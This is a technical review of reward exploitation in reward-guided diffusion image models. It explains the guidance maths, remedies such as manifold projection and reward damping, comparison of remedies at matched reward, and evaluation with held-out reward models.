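# Measuring what remedies for reward exploitation gain and cost in guided diffusion

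## How reward guidance works, and what is done when it is exploited

Diffusion models, the neural networks behind most text-to-image systems, turn random noise into a picture over tens or hundreds of small steps. Because the picture forms gradually, a second network can steer it as it develops. In reward guidance, that second network is a reward model, which gives an image a score. At each step, the reward model supplies the direction in which the score would rise, and the sampler moves the image a little that way. The diffusion model stays frozen, so one model can work with many different rewards.

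When guidance is strong, the reward keeps rising while the image gets worse. Reward exploitation (also known as reward hacking or over-optimization) is a rise in the guiding reward that does not reflect a better image. Researchers have proposed many remedies, which change the sampler or the reward to reduce exploitation. Nearly all of them also lower the reward that guidance reaches, which makes it hard to tell how much they help.

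### From noise to image

Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$t$ runs from 0 (a clean image) to $T$ (pure noise), and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step it runs the network, removes a little of the predicted noise, and often adds a little fresh noise, until it reaches $x_0$.

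If the network can predict the noise in $x_t$, simple rearrangement gives a guess at the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This is the clean-image estimate, and the rearrangement is called Tweedie's formula. With a perfect network, the estimate equals the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. This average is blurry early in sampling, when thousands of different images could have produced $x_t$, and sharp late in sampling, when only a few similar ones could have. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) reports that the estimate is accurate at low noise but close to random at high noise, even for simple two-dimensional data.

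### The guidance update

Most reward models expect clean images, so guidance scores the clean-image estimate and works back from there to the noisy image:

$$x_{t-1} = \text{step}(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$$

The first term is the ordinary sampling step, and the second is the gradient of the reward $r$ multiplied by the guidance strength $s$. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) writes the same update with a minus sign because it minimizes a loss. This update with no remedy added is plain guidance, the baseline for every comparison.

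A value of $s$ means little outside its own study, because rewards and samplers differ in scale. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) sets $s$ to 0.2 in most experiments, while an ablation in *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) uses 300.

The oldest version is classifier guidance, where the reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to a requested class such as "hen". Text-to-image work mostly uses learned scores for how attractive an image is or how well it matches the prompt. The aesthetic predictor that Goyal and colleagues use was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were trained on human preferences among generated images, and the CLIP score measures how well an image fits its text.

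### How a score can rise without a better image

A change too small for a person to notice can flip an image classifier's label, and the standard way to find such a change (an adversarial example) is to follow the classifier's gradient. Guidance also follows a network's gradient, repeatedly. Nothing in ordinary training prevents the same result, because a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) reproduces a proof of this.

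In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed the problem by removing the diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps toward a class such as "goldfinch". The result resembled the bird when they used a classifier trained on noisy images, but was unrecognizable when they used an off-the-shelf classifier, the kind that training-free guidance relies on. They also found that the guiding loss could fall to a low level during full sampling runs even when the guidance had failed, so a low loss alone is no evidence that guidance worked.

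Realistic images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold. Each denoising step of the diffusion model pulls the sample toward this manifold, but the reward gradient can still pull it off. The reward model is then scoring an image unlike its training data, and its score becomes unreliable, as *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that the pull toward the manifold is weakest at high noise, where the clean-image estimate can be worst. They tested this on toy data lying on two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space, using identical networks that differed only in what they predicted. Under the same strong guidance, 93.3% of samples stayed near the lines when the network predicted the clean point directly, compared with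 0.5% when it predicted the noise. The base model therefore matters as well as the reward, because recovering a clean point from predicted noise means dividing by a number close to zero early in sampling, which magnifies every error.

The failures take several forms:

- Color and contrast go too far. Zhai and colleagues describe high-contrast, oversaturated images that score well and look unnatural.
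- Odd texture builds up. In face reconstruction, *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025) reports that reward gradients mainly add fine detail such as wrinkles, with artifacts at high strength.
- Parts of the prompt vanish. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, guided the text-to-image model FLUX.1 with a reward for blueness and got flat blue pictures without the artist or the candles in the prompt. A reward for brightness inside a circle removed a welder from the frame.
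- Images become alike. With strong guidance toward bird species, one of Lee and Lee's models repeated similar poses against uniform dark backgrounds. A second classifier still recognized the right species more often in its images (29.6%) than in those of a model that kept its variety (26.0%).

Exploitation is not inevitable. When Kim guided Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2, plain guidance also improved the average on all five of the other measures. When the CLIP score was the guide, it rose from 28.80 to 34.27, but all five other measures fell, including the aesthetic score (5.35 to 4.96) and ImageReward (0.99 to 0.62).

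### The ideal target and why guidance misses it

Some gain in reward is the point of the exercise, so theory needs a standard for how much is right. The usual one is the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of images from the unguided model, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. The distribution $p^*$ maximizes the average reward minus $1/\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $p$, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. An image that the unguided model would almost never produce stays rare under $p^*$ unless its reward is very high. If the reward $r$ is faulty and $\lambda$ is large, even perfect sampling from $p^*$ would favor images that exploit the fault.

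Practical guidance does not sample from $p^*$, because the exact method needs the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$, an average over every finished image that $x_t$ might become. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that this average is intractable. Plain guidance instead scores the clean-image estimate, a single picture that averages the possible images. The reward of this picture generally differs from the average reward of those images, and the difference, called the Jensen gap, can be large when the images vary a lot. Kim measured the consequence on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that one guided step at high noise, where the coarse structure takes shape, raised HPSv2 less than half as much as one at low noise.

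Dandapanthula and Boffi show that overshooting can occur without a neural reward or a badly trained model. They analyze a close relative of plain guidance that scores one randomly drawn finished image at each step, using Gaussian data and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a best point, so that everything has a closed form. In a direction where $\lambda$ times the data's variance equals 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the best point and shrinks the variance to a third of its original value. By their formulas, the method they analyze moves the mean about 8% past the best point and shrinks the variance to about 14%, so its samples score too high and look too alike.

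Lowering the guidance strength does not fix this. If $\lambda$ drops until the variance is right, the same formulas still put the mean about 77% of the way to the best point, compared with 67% under the tilt. A remedy could therefore do something that weaker guidance cannot.

### Four kinds of remedy

Manifold projection changes the direction of the update by keeping the part of the reward gradient that runs along the data manifold and removing the part that points away from it. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) estimates where the manifold lies using a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Yang and colleagues object that this treats the manifold as flat, when the manifold of real images is curved.

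Yang and colleagues propose a shell constraint, which changes the update's length. High-dimensional Gaussian noise nearly always has almost the same length, so an ordinary random sampling step lands on a thin spherical shell around its predicted center. The constraint keeps the step on this shell but lets the reward gradient influence where on it the step lands.

Using a robust reward changes the source of the gradient. Kawar and colleagues replaced the usual classifier with one trained on images altered to fool it, because the gradients of such classifiers tend to show features a person would recognize. Other variants require less computation. For example, Shen and colleagues keep the original network and average its gradient over several randomly altered copies of the clean-image estimate.

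An ensemble guides the sampler with several reward models at once, in the hope that a pattern that inflates one model's score will not inflate the others. Goyal and colleagues, for example, use a weighted sum of the aesthetic score and PickScore. How well this works presumably depends on how different the models are, and these two both build on CLIP.

### Evidence from neighboring methods

Studies of remedies often examine one of two methods related to guidance. One is noise optimization, which adjusts the random noise fed into the sampler and leaves the sampling steps unchanged. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the sampler produces a whole image in 100 steps, the reward model scores it, the gradient is used to change the noise, and the cycle repeats 50 times. Because the reward model scores a finished image, errors in the clean-image estimate don't affect the result. But 50 rounds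 give the optimizer many chances to find a flaw in the reward model. An earlier noise-optimization method, given a prompt for a fly, produced an image with a high aesthetic score but no fly.

Fine-tuning changes the diffusion model's weights, and therefore its output for every prompt. Exploitation develops during training. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rewards that keep rising late in training while artifacts appear, colors oversaturate and styles become monotonous. These symptoms resemble those seen under guidance, but the causes may differ. Guidance always has access to the reward's gradient, while some fine-tuning methods use only the reward score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relays a hypothesis that direct access to the gradient makes exploitation more likely.

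A remedy that works in one setting may therefore fail in another. A projection that corrects errors in the clean-image estimate has nothing to correct in noise optimization, but a better reward model could plausibly help in all three settings.

### Remedy or weaker guidance?

Turning down $s$ usually lowers both the reward and the damage, so a remedy that lowers both may be no better than turning down $s$. Goyal and colleagues compared existing methods under aesthetic guidance, with every figure relative to the unguided model. Manifold projection reached a reward of 1.15 and a drift of 2.3 on CMMD, a distance between sets of images. FreeDoM, a guidance method without the projection, reached a reward of 1.27 and a drift of 3.1. Projection may have kept the images closer to the manifold, or it may just have applied weaker guidance. We can't tell which from these two results without knowing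 FreeDoM's drift at a reward of 1.15.

In fine-tuning, a common remedy for reward exploitation is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without the penalty once they had reached comparable rewards, and found similar exploitation in both. The penalty had mostly slowed the process down, so in a comparison at any fixed training step it would have appeared to prevent exploitation.

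*Explore or Converge?* (2026) avoids this problem by training every method until its aesthetic score is close to 6.0 before comparing the other measures. The same check takes less work with guidance, because nothing needs retraining and the strength is a single number. Lee and Lee ran each of their models at five to ten guidance strengths.

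## Curves of reward against realism, and the gain at matched reward

To tell whether a remedy does more than weaken guidance, researchers can run plain guidance at many strengths, plot reward against realism, and then plot a second curve for the remedy. The difference in realism between the two curves at the same reward is what the remedy adds.

### Building a curve

A researcher first fixes the prompts and random seeds for all methods. Each seed determines the starting noise, so a lucky draw tends to help every method. The researcher then runs plain guidance at a range of strengths, from zero up to the point where the images are clearly broken. Each strength produces a set of images, whose mean reward and distance from a reference set give one point on the plot. Connecting the points in order of strength traces the curve.

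The reference set can come from the unguided model or from real images. Distance from the unguided model measures drift. The unguided model gets a perfect score by construction, so any change counts as damage, even an improvement. Distance from real images avoids this, because guidance can also move the output closer to the reference set. But there are no photographs to match a prompt such as "an astronaut riding a unicorn", so text-to-image studies often use the unguided model instead.

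Each remedy needs to be tested across a range of its own settings, which may not include guidance strength. For their PickScore-guided curves, Goyal and colleagues varied the number of images in methods that choose among candidates, and the strength or number of repeated steps in methods that follow a gradient. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, pull a group of developing images toward the highest-scoring one. A softer version of their method has a setting that moves the target between the group's average and its best member.

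Testing a remedy at several settings gives several pairs of reward and realism scores. Researchers usually report the Pareto front, which is the set of points that no other point beats on both measures. This favors whichever method was tried at more settings, since some settings will look good by luck. One safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of seeds and report results on another. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steepest Guidance* when they tuned the scale for each method.

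Both curves also have to use the same reward model on the reward axis, which takes some care when the remedy replaces the reward. If an ensemble of the aesthetic score and PickScore guides one run and the aesthetic score alone guides the other, plotting the aesthetic score will tend to favor the second run.

### Gain at matched reward and the exchange rate

Let $D_{\text{plain}}(R)$ be the distance from the reference set when plain guidance reaches a mean reward of $R$, and let $D_{\text{remedy}}(R)$ be the same for the remedy. The gain at matched reward is

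$$G(R) = D_{\text{plain}}(R) - D_{\text{remedy}}(R)$$

A positive gain means that the remedy's images are closer to the reference set than those of plain guidance with the same reward. The two methods rarely reach exactly the same reward, so researchers interpolate between neighboring points. They can only do this for rewards that both curves cover. If the remedy never reaches the highest rewards of plain guidance, its gain at those rewards is undefined.

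The same plot also shows how much more reward the remedy reaches at matched realism, that is, at the same distance. Few papers vary strength widely enough for either comparison, but individual results sometimes happen to match closely enough to compare. In the aesthetic experiments of Goyal and colleagues, FreeDoM reached a reward of 1.27 with a CMMD of 3.138. Their own method, UniCoDe, which combines reward gradients with selection among candidates, reached 1.61 at a nearly equal CMMD of 3.123. However, the two methods differed on FID (1.184 and 1.027), and UniCoDe used 500 sampling steps where FreeDoM used 100.

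Sometimes the comparison is clear without matching rewards. With PickScore as the guide, manifold projection reached a relative reward of 1.029 with a CMMD of 1.575, while FreeDoM reached a higher reward, 1.044, with a lower and therefore more realistic CMMD, 1.521. Lowering FreeDoM's reward to 1.029 would presumably have widened its lead in realism, so projection seems to have had a negative gain over FreeDoM at these settings.

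Supporters of a remedy often describe it as a good trade, with a little reward given up for a lot of realism. The exchange rate puts a number on this. If plain guidance starts at reward $R_A$ and distance $D_A$, and the remedy ends at $R_B$ and $D_B$, the rate is

$$\frac{D_A - D_B}{R_A - R_B}$$

A high exchange rate is not enough to justify a remedy, because turning guidance down has an exchange rate too. When guidance is very strong, the last bit of reward greatly reduces realism, so almost any way of giving up that reward has a high rate. The remedy should therefore be compared with plain guidance turned down until it also reaches $R_B$. Both rates then have the same denominator, the reward given up, so the remedy's rate is higher exactly when its gain at matched reward is positive.

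### The best possible curve

For one measure of distance, theory gives the best curve that any method could achieve. The measure is the KL divergence from the unguided model, and the curve belongs to the reward-tilted distribution $p^*(x) = p(x)e^{\lambda r(x)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that some other method produces images with distribution $q$. Splitting $\log(q/p)$ into $\log(q/p^*) + \log(p^*/p)$ and averaging over $q$ gives

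$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \log Z$$

The terms $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ and $\log Z$ are the same for every distribution $q$ that has the same mean reward as $p^*$. Only $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ can differ, and it is zero when $q$ is $p^*$ and positive otherwise. So no distribution reaches that reward with a lower KL divergence from the unguided model. Raising $\lambda$ from zero traces out the whole curve.

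The identity also shows that, at matched reward, any method's excess KL over the best possible is exactly its divergence from $p^*$. The slope of the best curve at each point is $\lambda$, so giving up a small amount of reward there lowers the KL by about $\lambda$ times that amount. The curve gets steeper as the reward rises.

All of this also applies to data other than images. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same point for diffusion over discrete data, and describes current inference-time methods as different approximations to the same ideal.

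The trouble with KL is that nobody can measure it directly on the finished images of a large diffusion model. Takakura and colleagues derive a related quantity that is easier to compute. For a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the KL divergence between guided and unguided sampling paths is

$$\int \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|g_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]dt$$

where $g_t$ is the guidance added at time $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random noise. This path KL is an upper limit on the KL between the finished images. It can be too high, since two samplers may take different routes to similar images.

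Their own method follows the gradient of the average reward over the images that a noisy image might become. They prove that, in its ideal form, it raises the mean reward by $\lambda\Gamma$ at a path KL of $\lambda^2\Gamma/2$, where $\Gamma$ summarizes how strongly the reward responds to guidance along the way. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, doubling the improvement in reward would quadruple the path KL. In practice $\Gamma$ changes with $\lambda$, but the formula suggests why early improvements add less path KL than later ones of the same size.

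The best curve has limits as a standard of quality. Studies of real images have to replace KL with measures such as FID or CMMD, and the distribution with the lowest KL may not have the lowest FID. The curve is also best only for the reward plotted on the axis, with whatever faults that reward has.

### A worked example

When the data are Gaussian, the best curve and the curve for plain guidance have exact formulas. The figures in this example were calculated for this report from the formulas of Dandapanthula and Boffi. Each "image" is a single number, which the unguided model draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is $-(x-2)^2$, so the best value is $x = 2$ and the unguided model's mean reward is −5.

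Their formulas are for scoring one random finished image at each step, but for this reward the average gradient over such draws equals the gradient at the clean-image estimate, so the results apply to plain guidance as well. At scale $\lambda$ the guided samples are Gaussian, with mean $m$ and variance $v$:

$$m = 2\sqrt{\pi\lambda}\;e^{-\lambda}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{\lambda}), \qquad v = e^{-2\lambda}$$

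Here erfi is the imaginary error function. The mean reward is $-(m-2)^2 - v$, and the KL divergence from the unguided model, in nats, is $\tfrac12(m^2 + v - 1 - \ln v)$. At a scale of 1, plain guidance overshoots as described earlier ($m = 2.15$, $v = 0.14$), with a mean reward of −0.16 and a KL divergence of 2.88 nats.

The remedy is reward damping, which Dandapanthula and Boffi propose. It replaces the constant scale with

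$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda V_t}$$

where $V_t$ is the variance of the finished images that the current noisy image could still become. At the start of sampling $V_t$ is 1, so the scale is a third of its nominal value. By the end $V_t$ has fallen to 0 and the scale has risen to 1. For data like these, with equal variance in every direction, the schedule reproduces the reward-tilted distribution exactly, so damping lies on the best possible curve.

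Turning down the scale of plain guidance gives more than 99% of the KL reduction that damping gives at a scale of 1, with the same reward. At that scale, the KL is 2.88 nats with plain guidance and 1.10 nats with damping, a difference of 1.78 nats, and damping's reward is −0.78. Plain guidance reaches the same reward at a scale of 0.466, where its KL is only about 0.01 nats higher than damping's.

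The result is quite different at a reward of −0.16. Damping reaches this reward at a scale of 4.04 with a KL of 2.24 nats, compared with 2.88 for plain guidance at the same reward, so the gain is 0.64 nats. The table gives the KL at four matched rewards, with the required scales in parentheses.

| Mean reward | Plain guidance | Damping (best possible) | Gain from damping | Flow map guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
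| −1.93 | 0.414 (0.25) | 0.413 (0.36) | 0.001 | 0.455 |
| −0.78 | 1.115 (0.466) | 1.105 (1.00) | 0.011 | 1.242 |
| −0.24 | 2.106 (0.75) | 1.967 (2.83) | 0.139 | 2.260 |
| −0.16 | 2.884 (1.00) | 2.242 (4.04) | 0.642 | 2.593 |

At low rewards, remedies can gain almost nothing because plain guidance is already close to the best curve. Damping is therefore of little use under gentle guidance but matters a lot under strong guidance, so results from testing only one of these ranges would not hold for the other.

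The exchange rates show the same thing. Starting from plain guidance at a scale of 1, damping at the same nominal scale saves 2.87 nats per unit of reward lost, while turning plain guidance down to the same reward saves 2.86. The rate depends heavily on the starting scale. Plain guidance saves about 9.5 nats per unit of reward going from a scale of 1 to 0.75, but only 0.6 going from 0.466 to 0.25. A remedy with a rate of 3 would therefore be much worse than turning down plain guidance over the first range and much better over the second. The curve's steepness near a scale of 1 also makes the gain harder to measure, because a mismatch of just 0.01 in reward would shift it by roughly 0.1 nats.

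The table's last column is for flow map reward guidance, which scores the finished image at the end of the sampler's deterministic path. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that its mean never overshoots the reward's best point. At the three lower rewards, however, it has a higher KL than plain guidance, because it shrinks the variance too much for the reward it reaches. At a reward of −0.16, its KL is lower. Since the curves cross, neither method is better at every reward, and a comparison at one matched reward could favor either, depending on the reward chosen.

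### What the theory predicts beyond this example

In the Gaussian setting, plain guidance overshoots the point of highest reward once $\lambda$ times the data's variance exceeds about 0.85. The variance of the guided samples shrinks exponentially with $\lambda$, whereas under exact tilting it falls only as $1/(1+2\lambda)$ when the data's variance is 1. The overshoot and the excess shrinkage account for the gap at the bottom of the table.

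Scoring several random finished images at each step and combining them would make the method exact with infinitely many images, but Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that adding images helps very slowly. With $k$ images per step, the final samples can differ from those of the one-image method by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$, so doubling the limit that applies at 8 images takes 4,096 images. Each extra image also requires more computation, whereas damping adds none.

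Damping also fails when the reward differs between clusters but is constant within each one. Suppose the data form two separate clusters of equal size, and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty from everything in one of them. When the penalty is large, exact tilting moves nearly all of the samples to the better cluster. Guidance leaves half in each, however many finished images it scores, because the reward's gradient is zero within a cluster, and rescaling it has no effect. Generating $n$ samples and keeping the one with the highest reward does work, and picks the better cluster with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$. In a simulation with four samples, this picked the better cluster 93.1% of the time, against a predicted 93.8%.

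This failure can leave samples too spread out instead of too alike. On data shaped like a checkerboard, with a reward centered on one spot, samples from exact tilting had a total variance of 0.46, while guidance gave 1.93 with one image per step and 1.40 with eight. A remedy designed to restore variety would therefore be the wrong one here.

### Damping on real images

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on FLUX.1. The real variance of images is unknown and differs by direction, so they tuned it as a setting. Most of the evidence is visual, with four images per condition. Damping keeps a welder that plain guidance removed. Under a reward for blueness, a fox keeps its orange fur with damping, while its sweater and the background turn blue. With ImageReward as the reward, the damped image of an archaeologist includes a brush that plain guidance left out.

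These comparisons do not hold the reward fixed, and their scales are hard to compare. For the welder, the plain runs used scales of 100 and 50, and the damped run used a nominal 100 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the damping formula, that run's scale starts at 33 and does not pass 50 until about 91% of the way from noise to image. The experiments rescaled every gradient to the same length, so the scale directly controls the strength of guidance at each step. The damped run was therefore guided more weakly than even the plain run at 50 for most of the process. The welder may have survived because of the shape of the schedule or because the guidance was weak.

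The picture of the artist by candlelight is closer to a fair test, because the weaker plain run had a scale of 30, near the damped run's starting value of 33. For an image of an outdoor market, the damped run instead started at 67, above the stronger plain run's 50. So weaker guidance cannot explain every improvement, but measuring how much it explains would require a sweep of plain guidance.

Numbers are available for one experiment, in which the prompt was for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Over 20 images per condition, the model's average probability of "yes" was 0.781 ± 0.074 without guidance, 0.626 ± 0.104 with plain guidance and 0.826 ± 0.029 with damping, where the ranges are two standard errors.

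The guiding reward fell under plain guidance, which looks more like guidance failing to raise the reward than exploiting it, although Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the result as reward hacking. Damping clearly did better than plain guidance at a nominal scale of 100, but its lead over no guidance is within the uncertainty. Scoring eight images per step gave 0.776, but that run used a scale of 50, so either the extra images or the lower scale could explain why it beat plain guidance. When the best of 16 images was kept, all four conditions scored between 0.901 and 0.914.

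None of these figures measures realism, so they cannot show the gain at matched reward. The Gaussian results show that damping can beat weaker guidance, and by how much under ideal conditions, but the size of that benefit for images is still unknown.

### Reward against diversity in fine-tuning

Curves of this kind have a longer history in fine-tuning. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and HPSv2 by passing the reward's gradient back into the model's weights. They first proved that when training maximizes reward alone, with nothing to limit drift, the ideal model produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or a handful of images if several tie. This is the end of the reward-tilted curve where $\lambda$ is infinite. This loss of variety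 happens even with a perfect reward, so it doesn't prove on its own that the reward is faulty.

They compared three ways to hold the model back:

- A KL penalty during training, which mainly slows exploitation. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours.
- Scaling down the weight changes after training, which moves the model part of the way back to its starting point.
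- Annealed importance guidance (AIG), their own method. It blends the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models during sampling, relying on the original at high noise and on the fine-tuned model at low noise.

AIG and reward damping both limit the reward's influence early in sampling, when the composition takes shape, and let it grow later. AIG blends two models to do this, while reward damping rescales a gradient. Drawing a curve takes much less compute with AIG or weight scaling, because a new setting needs no new training run.

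For the diversity axis, Jena and colleagues chose 40 complex prompts and generated 50 images for each, with the same seeds for every method. They measured distance from the original model with FID and recall, the share of the original model's images that fall near the new ones. They also introduced a spectral distance. It takes the covariance matrix of the image features, finds its eigenvalues (the variances along the main directions of spread), and compares them with the original model's:

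$$\sum_i \left(\lambda_i^{\text{new}} - \lambda_i^{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

A model that changes the style of every image but keeps the same variety has a spectral distance of zero, the best possible score. This suits a study of diversity, since users may want the change of style. But the spectral distance would also miss exploitation that shifts every image equally toward oversaturated color.

With PickScore as the training reward, AIG had the best curve on all of these measures. How the other methods compared depended on the measure. Weight scaling was competitive on FID but had low recall and a high spectral distance, especially on the larger model, SDXL. It generally beat the KL penalty under PickScore, but the order reversed under HPSv2, where AIG's lead was also smaller. A ranking of remedies under one reward may therefore not hold under another.

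The reward and diversity figures came from different prompts, so a point on these curves does not describe a single set of images. In a human study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, AIG did better on diversity and quality than the fine-tuned model without any restraint. People did not compare AIG with the KL penalty or weight scaling at matched reward, so the votes support using some restraint, but the evidence that AIG is the best kind comes from the automatic measures.

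### Later curves

More recent work has plotted other quantities against reward, and some of the curves make it harder to compare methods at matched reward. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) steers sampling with a model fine-tuned on human preferences. As the guidance weight rises, the rewards improve up to a weight of about 6 and then drop, while the images become less natural and eventually chaotic. Two different weights can therefore give the same reward. A fair comparison uses the lower one, because it gives more natural images at that reward. If the comparison started from a weight beyond the peak, a remedy could raise both reward and realism and seem more effective than it is, because lowering the guidance weight could also raise both.

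A curve can also flatten. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026), the targeted rewards generally keep rising with guidance strength, while scores from CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ, two networks that predict image quality without a reference image, improve on the baseline and then level off. Stronger guidance may do no harm over this range, or these networks may not detect the harm. Either way, reducing guidance does not improve these scores, so they show little damage for a remedy to repair.

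Takakura and colleagues guided images toward blueness and used ImageReward as a stand-in for drift from the unguided model, reasoning that it reflects how well an image matches its prompt. They then compared their method with a regularized version, which adds a pull back toward the unguided model. The regularized version had higher ImageReward at the same blueness, which shows that the pull does more than reduce blueness. However, ImageReward does not measure distance from the unguided model, since it can rise above that model's level. Making something blue that should be yellow may also lower the score even if the image still looks realistic.

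Their main comparison with other methods reports only reward. On FLUX.1, with a prompt about a golden-yellow lion, their method raised ImageReward from 0.05 to 1.66, while a competing guidance method reached 0.45 and a selection method reached 0.92. They tuned the scales of the two guidance methods separately, which is fairer than using one scale for both. But without a realism measure for each result, we can't tell which method has the better curve of reward against realism.

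*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, plots reward against five image statistics and marks each one's value in real ImageNet photographs, since an image can have too little of a property as well as too much. The study compares preference training on an ordinary base model with the same training on a model already corrected with the help of a discriminator, a network that tells real images from generated ones. The corrected model has the better curves, although each curve rests on only three strengths. It also has the better curves when reward is measured by ImageReward or a newer aesthetic predictor, both held out, instead of HPSv2.

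## Scoring with reward models that did not guide the image

A held-out reward is a reward model that scores the finished images but had no part in guiding them. Like distance from a reference set, it is a way to check a rising reward, but it needs no reference images. The held-out score should rise too if guidance has improved the images, and lag behind or fall if guidance has only exploited a flaw in the guiding reward.

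### The held-out reward gap

Reward models use different scales, so each gain first has to be expressed in standard deviations. The held-out reward gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\bar r_g - \bar r_g^{\,0}}{\sigma_g} - \frac{\bar r_h - \bar r_h^{\,0}}{\sigma_h}$$

Here $\bar r_g$ and $\bar r_h$ are the guided images' mean scores on the guiding and held-out rewards, and the superscript 0 marks the same means for the base model. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores among the base model's images for the same prompt. Pooling all prompts would inflate $\sigma$, because some prompts score higher than others regardless of the image.

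Exploitation would make the gap between the guiding score and the held-out score grow as guidance gets stronger, but so could a difference in what the two models reward. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore as mostly tracking aesthetic appeal, while ImageReward puts more weight on how well the image matches the text. Guidance that made every picture more beautiful without changing its content would therefore raise PickScore's score more than ImageReward's.

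Selecting high-scoring images also produces some gap, even without any optimization. If two scores correlate at 0.6, images chosen to be one standard deviation higher on the first will average only 0.6 standard deviations higher on the second. Best-of-N, which generates several images and keeps the one with the highest reward, is therefore a useful baseline for the gap.

A held-out score that drops below the base model's is stronger evidence of reward exploitation. It also comes closer to meeting the stricter definition in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, which requires performance on the true objective to get worse.

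A small gap is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) tracked held-out ImageReward through a fine-tuning run. In the first 30 steps it rose from 0.84 to 1.12, while a measure of the variety among images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later reached about 1.2, with variety at roughly half its original level. A score computed one image at a time cannot measure how alike the images have become, so the study reports held-out rewards but does not use them to measure reward hacking.

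### Circular evaluation and shared error

Evaluation is circular when it scores images with the network that guided them or with a closely related one. Reuse of the same network is easy to spot, but recognizing a related one takes some knowledge of how the scoring models were made, because many are derived from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

| Grader | Starting point |
|---|---|
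| CLIP score | CLIP itself |
| Aesthetic score | a small network on top of CLIP features |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | the same large CLIP model (ViT-H/14), fine-tuned on human preferences |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a different image-and-text network |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model |
| VQAScore | the probability that a question-answering model says "yes" when asked if the image shows the prompt |

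*ReNO* (2024) reports that PickScore and HPSv2 are built on the same model, and that HPSv2 and ImageReward both use prompts from the DiffusionDB collection. Reward models with different architectures can therefore share training data. Vision-language models are only partly separate from the CLIP family. According to *DRM* (2026), they take in images through a CLIP-style encoder, which makes them less sensitive to an image's structural integrity.

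If two reward models make the same errors, exploiting one also raises the other's score. Suppose the guiding score is $G = Q + E_g$ and the held-out score is $H = Q + E_h$, where $Q$ is true quality and $E_g$ and $E_h$ are errors. All three components are Gaussian with variance 1, and the errors are independent of quality but have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Suppose someone selects images that average 2 points higher on $G$.

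$G$ has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with $Q$, so true quality rises by $2 \times 1/2 = 1.0$ point. The covariance of $G$ and $H$ is $1 + 0.5$, so the held-out score rises by $2 \times 1.5/2 = 1.5$ points, a third of which comes from error that $G$ and $H$ share.

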